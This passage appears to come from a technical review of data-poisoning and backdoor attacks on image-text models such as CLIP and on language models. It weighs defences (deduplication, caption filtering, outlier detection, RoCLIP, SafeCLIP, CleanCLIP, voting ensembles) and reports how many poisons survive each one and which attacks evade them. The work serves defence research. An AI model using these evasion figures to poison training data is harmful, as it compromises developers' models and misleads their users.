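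A filter that removes 90% of the poisons and 90% of the clean data cuts the poison count to a tenth but leaves both shares unchanged. It therefore protects a model if the attack's success depends on the count, but not if it depends on a share. Training can also offset the drop in count by repeating the data that remains. According to *Filter Like You Test* (2025), most filtering methods for DataComp, a benchmark for training CLIP models, keep the top 15% to 20% of pairs, and the model then trains on each of them five to seven times.

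Removing duplicates weakens some attacks more than others. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis dismissed it as a label-cleaning method that was never meant for security. Newer methods compare embeddings designed for detecting copies. The one in *MONET* recognises crops, mirror images and changed colours, and keeps a single version of each picture. *GPIC* (2026), which describes another open image dataset, sets a stricter limit for groups of five or more similar images than for smaller groups. Both methods would catch the thousand identical copies in the LAION-400M test. An attack on a concept would lose far fewer samples, because it can use a different picture for each one. Aubin and colleagues checked their threshold on ordinary duplicates, so its effect on images deliberately altered to escape detection is unknown.

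Developers have also begun to replace the captions. *Mage-Flow* and *MONET* both use captions written by vision-language models. In *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a model also compares each new caption with its image and discards captions that mention things the image doesn't show. A photograph of a cat with a caption about a dog would be relabelled as a cat. Attacks that rely on mislabelled images may therefore fail however many images the attacker publishes. Altered images could still work if they also deceive the captioning model.

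These pipelines are for image generators, and filters for other data can be much less selective about content. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined a service that feeds deliberately faulty code to AI companies' web crawlers. Two-thirds of its samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, but 93.6% passed a standard filter for code, nearly the same share as for real code (95.0%). The study also found 564 documents from this and similar tools in Common Crawl, the web archive behind many training sets, and one page in FineWeb, a finished dataset for language models. For code, an attacker's main obstacle thus seems to be getting samples collected.

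### Whether larger datasets are safer

The measures differ most in what they imply about the difficulty of an attack as the dataset grows. That difficulty also depends on whether the number of poisons an attacker can place stays constant or grows with the web. An artist has a fixed number of pictures, however large the dataset becomes. Someone who can tamper with one in every 10,000 web pages can place more poisons as developers collect more pages. The table shows how a tenfold increase in dataset size affects each attacker.

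| View | Poisons needed | Attacker with a fixed number | Attacker with a fixed share of the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-set share | ten times as many | harder | no different |
| Count | the same | no different | easier |
| Class share, all subjects grow | ten times as many | harder | no different |
| Class share, only other subjects grow | the same | no different | easier |

Souly and colleagues are describing the second attacker when they argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because the opportunities to insert text expand with the dataset while the number of poisons required hardly changes. The prices for images only partly support the claim that opportunities expand with the dataset. Between Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M, the number of images that $1,000 could buy rose almost as fast as the size of the dataset. LAION-2B-en is nearly six times as large as LAION-400M,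 but the same sum bought only slightly more images. The datasets also differ in age, which may explain part of this.

For backdoors with a rare trigger, the evidence suggests that a larger dataset makes an attack no harder, at least for simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. For attacks that override a common concept, the evidence suggests that a larger dataset does make the attack harder if all subjects grow together. In the image generator that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch, the number of poisons needed rose in line with the amount of related clean data. A developer can also make rare concepts harder to attack by adding images of them, without enlarging the whole dataset by much. *Mage-Flow* added such images to improve quality, and under the class-share view each one increases the number of poisons an attacker needs.

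The strength of a general preference seems to depend on a poisoned share of the data rather than on the number of poisons. Graf and colleagues trained language models to favour one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing, without any trigger. They held the poisoned share of tokens constant while the training text grew twentyfold along with the model. The resulting bias stayed roughly the same, especially at higher doses, even though the number of poisons also grew twentyfold. Text about the two companies presumably grew at the same rate, so the result can't separate the effect of the whole-set share from that of the class share. Even at the same poisoned share, larger models kept less of the bias after later training on clean conversations. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and one eleven times as large kept less than 15%.

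## What each measure implies for defences

A defender can remove suspicious samples before training, limit what the model learns from them, or repair the model afterwards. If a filter catches a fraction *r* of the poisons and mistakenly discards a fraction *c* of the clean data, the poison count falls from *p* to *p* × (1 − *r*), and both shares fall by a factor of about (1 − *c*)/(1 − *r*). A filter that catches 99% of poisons leaves 3 out of 300 but 400 out of 40,000. The catch rate a filter needs therefore depends on how many poisons the attacker can place and how few are enough for the attack to succeed.

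### Checking whether images match their captions

To defend against their sheep attack, Yang and colleagues used a separate, unpoisoned CLIP model to measure the cosine distance between each image and its caption. Clean pairs clustered around 0.75 and poisoned pairs around 0.85, so the team removed every pair above 0.80. After the model was fine-tuned on the remaining data, the first aeroplane in a sheep search ranked about 49th on average instead of 2nd, close to its rank of 51st with a clean model. Ordinary searches worked almost as well as before.

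This filter scores each pair independently of the others, so it catches the same fraction of poisons whether there are 25 or 25,000. It protects the model only if the poisons it misses are too few for the attack to succeed.

The scoring in this test relied on a clean model, which a developer training from scratch may not have. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, tried the same idea on a million pairs, scoring them with the model they were training after one pass over the data. They even set the threshold using knowledge of which pairs were poisoned. The table shows how much clean data they had to discard to remove 75% or 95% of the poisons.

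| Poisoning rate | Clean data lost, 75% of poisons removed | Clean data lost, 95% removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 15.7% | 38.1% |
| 0.01% | 44.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

At the higher poisoning rates, the model had probably already learned to treat the poisoned pairs as matching. Even at the lowest rate, removing 75% or 85% of the poisons only cut the attack's success on single images from 94% to 58%. The lowest rate seems to mean 50 poisons per image, so about 8 to 12 would have remained, which was apparently still enough for the attack to succeed on many images.

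A similarity filter also fails if the image and caption match, as they do in clean-label backdoors. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) tested a different detector, which looks for samples with an unusually low training loss. It caught 65% of 1,500 poisons with a visible patch and false captions, but only 3 of 1,500 when the captions were correct.

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CASCADE, a two-stage detector designed to separate the pairs whose similarity scores overlap. The first stage uses part of a captioning model to turn each image's embedding into a text embedding. It then compares how well the image matches this generated embedding with how well it matches its actual caption. Pairs with a small difference pass as clean, the *q* pairs with the largest difference become a reference set of suspected poisons, and the rest remain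 undecided.

The second stage compares the undecided captions with those in the reference set. Poisoned captions tend to be alike because they all name the same destination. If the undecided poisons come from the same distribution as the reference set, the method limits the probability of missing one to a level *ε* that the defender chooses, so it could miss *εp* poisons on average. This limit doesn't cover poisons that the first stage passed as clean.

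Across nine backdoor attacks on Conceptual Captions, catching every poison meant wrongly flagging 5.79% of clean pairs on average. In a set of 3 million, that is about 174,000 pairs. The tests used a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or about 15,000 poisons. With only 300 poisons and the same error rate, about one flagged pair in 580 would be a poison. If there were fewer than *q* poisons, the reference set would also contain some clean pairs, so small attacks may be harder to detect than those tested.

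### Looking for outliers

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) look for poisons by their position among the other samples. They train CLIP on the untrusted data, then compare each image's embedding with a random batch of 2,048 pairs. Images that share a trigger form a cluster far from clean images. But if poisons make up 0.01% of the dataset, a batch contains only 0.2 poisons on average, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours in the batch are usually clean and far away, which makes it an outlier.

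This detector works better when the whole-set share is low. One version compares the distance to an image's 16th-nearest neighbour with the same distance for its neighbours. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one 99.9% of the time. At 10%, where a batch contains about 205 poisons, this fell to 63%. Using the 256th-nearest neighbour instead brought it back to almost 100%.

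To test the detector as a defence, the researchers removed the most outlying 10% of 2.3 million pairs and retrained the model. A patch trigger's success rate fell from 100% to zero, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. A trigger that imitates a photo filter still worked 9.6% of the time, and an attack with three triggers and three destinations 15% of the time.

A filter need not catch every poison to stop an attack, as the result for a backdoor with correct captions shows. That attack used about 1,600 poisons. Catching 95% of them would have required flagging 11.5% of the clean data, so removing 10% of the data must have left at least about 80 poisons in the training set. The attack's success rate still fell from 95% to zero, presumably because too few poisons remained.

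### Breaking the association during training

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman's defence, RoCLIP, pairs each image with the most similar caption from a large random pool, instead of the image's own caption, in every second or third pass through the data. It also trains on altered copies of images and captions.

The reasoning is that clean pictures of dogs with captions about dogs produce similar gradients, so together they quickly move the image and caption embeddings closer. A picture of a deer with a caption about a truck has no such support from clean data, so early in training its image is still far from the truck captions, and the closest caption in the pool is usually about something other than trucks.

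On a million pairs, RoCLIP reduced the success rate of single-image attacks from 94% to 12.5%, and that of a backdoor attack with 150 poisons from 78% to zero. Using the pool every second pass held single-image success to 12.5% even when 1% of the data was poisoned, but zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 21.3%. In a smaller test, altered copies alone cut single-image success from 75% to 12.5% and backdoor success from 42% to 0.3%, so the pool accounts for only part of the protection.

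The same researchers later developed SafeCLIP (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023, *Better Safe than Sorry*). It first trains the image and text networks separately for five passes, so that similar images cluster together and similar captions do too, before training on image-caption pairs. After one pass on the pairs at a low learning rate, it puts the pairs with the highest image-caption similarity in a "safe" set. The model then learns to match images with captions from the safe pairs only, and the set grows by 1% of the data per pass.

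SafeCLIP reduced single-image success from 94% to zero on both 1 million and 3 million pairs, with little change in average accuracy. Its protection depends on the poisoning rate, at least at high rates. On 1 million pairs, the attack succeeded on one of 16 images at a rate of 0.1%, and at 0.5% SafeCLIP could no longer separate most poisons from clean pairs.

### Whether sparse concepts have enough support

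Clean pairs about rare concepts may also lack support. In a million-pair dataset, RoCLIP's pool holds about 20,000 captions. If concepts were as common there as in LAION-Aesthetic, a word found in 0.04% of captions would occur about eight times in the pool, and "alien" less than twice. A clean picture of an alien would then often be matched with a caption about something else, as a poisoned image would be.

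SafeCLIP's starting set also suggests that many clean pairs in small datasets lack the support of similar examples. The set contained 6% of the pairs in a dataset of 100,000, 11% in one of 1 million and 18% in one of 3 million. Larger datasets contain more examples similar to a given pair, but a concept that stays rare as the dataset grows may benefit little.

Poisons can also support each other. SafeCLIP reports that many copies of an attacked image cluster tightly, and it adds a step to prevent this. Without that step, 12.5% to 25% of single-image attacks succeeded. For a sparse destination concept, such a cluster may outweigh the clean data. Yao and colleagues found that over half of ImageNet's classes had too few captions in a million-pair collection to supply even 30 poisons. For such a class, 35 new captions from an attacker might outnumber the existing ones.

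The support argument is therefore strongest when there are few poisons compared with clean data on the same concepts, so it is a version of the class-share view. The RoCLIP and SafeCLIP tests used random ImageNet classes as destinations and reported averages, so they don't show whether rare classes were less protected.

### Later tests of the same defences

Yao and colleagues tested both methods and CleanCLIP, which repairs a model after training, in 2025. The table compares their attack on single images, ToxicTextCLIP, with the earlier one that used ordinary captions. Both attacks used 35 poisons for each of 24 images in the Conceptual Captions sample.

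| Defence | Success of earlier attack | Success of ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 95.8% |
| RoCLIP | 33.3% | 70.8% |
| CleanCLIP | 45.8% | 75.0% |
| SafeCLIP | 25.0% | 64.2% |

Both attacks had the same number of poisons in the same amount of data, so no measure of the budget explains why one survived the defences so much better. The standard errors are about 9 or 10 percentage points, smaller than the gap between the attacks in every row.

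The defences also did worse against the earlier attack than their designers' tests suggested. This may be partly because Yao and colleagues trained for only 10 passes, compared with 24 and 48 in the original tests of RoCLIP and SafeCLIP. Huang, Erfani and colleagues likewise found that both methods stopped a patch trigger but failed against a single-image attack with about 230 poisons, though the 100% success rate they report for that attack is based on only one image.

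### Repairing a trained model

CleanCLIP fine-tunes a poisoned model on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs with two objectives. The model continues to match images with captions, and also learns to keep each image and each caption close to an altered copy of itself. An image with a trigger then has to resemble other versions of the same image instead of other images with the trigger.

Bansal and colleagues tested it on a patch trigger, varying the poison count and the size of the original training set separately.

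| Poisons | Original training pairs | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 million | 95.3% | 2.4% |
| 300 | 3 million | 98.1% | 3.7% |
| 1,500 | 3 million | 99.9% | 7.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 million | 98.9% | 10.9% |
| 1,500 | 500,000 | 99.7% | 24.7% |

Before the repair, the attack's success rate was close to its maximum in every row. Even 75 poisons gave a success rate of 95%, although Carlini and Terzis had measured a much weaker backdoor with the same number of poisons in a dataset of the same size. Bansal and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs instead of 1,024, which may have given each poison more influence.

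The poison's share of the whole dataset seems to affect how well the backdoor survives the repair. With the poison count fixed at 1,500, the backdoor survived better in smaller datasets, where the share was higher. Differences in settings exaggerate this trend, because the 7.7% success rate appears to come from a run that weighted the second objective eight times as heavily as the 24.7% run did. With the heavier weight in both cases, the success rate was 14% for 500,000 pairs and 7.7% for 3 million. The models trained on less data may also have been easier to fool for other reasons.

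Fine-tuning with the ordinary matching objective alone barely affected the backdoor, whose success rate stayed at 99.8%. The same kind of fine-tuning quickly nearly eliminated the sheep attack. After Yang and colleagues trained their poisoned model on 50 batches (6,400 pairs) of clean data from Visual Genome, a set of captioned photographs, the share of sheep searches with an aeroplane in the first ten results fell from 94% to 3%.

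The contrast fits the idea that clean data mainly counteracts poison that it contradicts. Visual Genome contains correctly captioned images of sheep, but no images with the patch. The attacks also differed in timing, since Yang and colleagues poisoned a finished model by fine-tuning, while Bansal and colleagues poisoned theirs from the start of training.

CleanCLIP needs trustworthy image-caption pairs, and with 10,000 of them instead of 100,000, the patch still worked 53% of the time. If a dataset has 1,500 poisons in 3 million pairs, a random 100,000 pairs would contain about 50 poisons, so a developer can't reuse part of the original data without checking it. Fine-tuning the image network on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images instead cut the patch's success rate to almost zero, but it adapts the model to a fixed set of classes.

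The repair also seems to work less well on triggers in text. Against Yao and colleagues' single-word trigger, CleanCLIP only reduced the share of searches with a destination image as the first result from 92.7% to 90.7%.

### Guarantees from voting

None of these defences guarantees protection against a new attack. Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the voting defence described earlier, does guarantee protection, up to a stated number of poisons. A fixed rule assigns each training sample to one model's part of the data based only on that sample's content, so adding a sample can't move any others.

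Suppose that for some input the winning class has *v*₁ votes and the runner-up has *v*₂. At worst, a poison moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up and reduces the gap by two. After *p* poisons, the gap is at least

*v*₁ − *v*₂ − 2*p*.

The prediction can't change if the number of poisons, *p*, is below (*v*₁ − *v*₂)/2, where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the votes for the top class and the runner-up. For example, if 700 of 1,000 models vote for the top class and 200 for the runner-up, no set of 249 added poisons can change the result. The guarantee also covers deleted samples. Altering an existing sample counts as one deletion and one addition, so it may affect two votes.

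The size of the dataset and the frequency of a concept affect the number guaranteed only indirectly, because each model needs enough data to vote correctly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test predictions against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, where each model needs more data, they could guarantee half against only nine, far fewer than the 500 poisons in a typical 1% attack. Wang and colleagues argue that the method is still within a constant factor of the best possible if the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true.

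The loss of accuracy is much greater for large image-text models. Even if every model votes the same way, withstanding 250 poisons takes at least 501 models. Splitting CLIP's 400 million pairs among them would leave about 800,000 pairs for each. Bansal and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 3 million pairs, and it recognised 19% of ImageNet images, compared with 59.6% for a version trained on the full 400 million. Models trained on 800,000 pairs would therefore be poor. A concept named in 0.04% of captions would have only about 320 examples in each model's share.

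Training 501 models on separate parts of the dataset takes no more passes over the data than training one, but the developer would have to store all of them and run every one for each query. Voting also requires the models to choose between fixed answers. Many systems instead use CLIP's embeddings directly, and embeddings from separately trained models can't simply be combined by voting.

### Fixed percentages and concept audits

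A filter that removes the most outlying 1% of 400 million pairs discards 4 million, which is 16,000 times the number of poisons in a 250-poison attack. It could still miss all 250, because web data contains many odd but unpoisoned pairs, and if more than 4 million of them score higher than the poisons, the filter will remove only those. For example, Huang, Erfani and colleagues found placeholder pictures with the text "this image is no longer available" among the top outliers in Conceptual Captions.

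The percentage removed doesn't show how many poisons remain. Random checks wouldn't help much either, since a reviewer would have to look at an average of 1.6 million pairs to find one of 250 poisons.

Checking each concept separately makes attacks on concepts much easier to find. Suppose a concept appears in 0.04% of the captions, or 160,000 pairs, and an attacker adds 3,200 poisons, 2% of that number. A random sample of 150 captions about the concept has a 95% chance of containing at least one poison. A sample from the whole dataset would need about 374,000 pairs for the same chance. The defender still has to audit every concept they want to protect, and checking 150 pairs for each of 10,000 concepts would mean 1.5 million checks.

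A fixed removal quota is also a poor choice within a single concept. Removing 1% of this concept's pairs would discard about 1,600, so at least half of the 3,200 poisons would remain even if the ranking were perfect. The audit should instead look for a suspicious group of pairs and remove the whole group.

Backdoors in CLIP are harder to find this way, because the poisoned captions name the destination and may be a tiny fraction of all the captions that do. If 300 poisons and 160,000 clean captions name a destination, a defender would have to sample about 1,600 of them for a 95% chance of finding a poison. Counting repeated captions could help when the poisons resemble each other. In Conceptual Captions, Huang, Erfani and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption, apparently there by accident. They reconstructed a cake-like pattern that made their own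 model choose that caption for 92% of ImageNet images, and another that made a publicly released model choose it for 99%.

The same procedure worked on only 45% and 13% of images in two attempts with an ordinary class, so they concluded that the cake pictures had created a real backdoor. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the search for the cake pattern started from a picture of a cake, while the other two searches started from random values.

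### Adding clean data

The illustrative model gives a rough estimate of how much extra clean data would protect a sparse concept. With *a* at 2%, an attack on a concept with 48,000 related pairs in 400 million needs about 1,000 poisons. Adding 432,000 clean pairs would raise the number of poisons needed to about 9,650 and enlarge the dataset by 0.1%. The estimate assumes that Shan and colleagues' 2% holds at this scale and in this kind of model. Their attacks on finished models suggest that clean data has to be added with each new batch of untrusted data, since samples from earlier training gave little protection.

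Extra clean data does far less against a new trigger, because none of it contains the trigger. When Bansal and colleagues trained on six times as much data with the same 1,500 poisons, the patch worked almost every time at both dataset sizes. So many poisons could have hidden a small protective effect, but it would have been too weak to stop the attack. Developers can't add clean examples of a trigger they don't know, so defending against new triggers means removing poisons, changing the training method or repairing the model.
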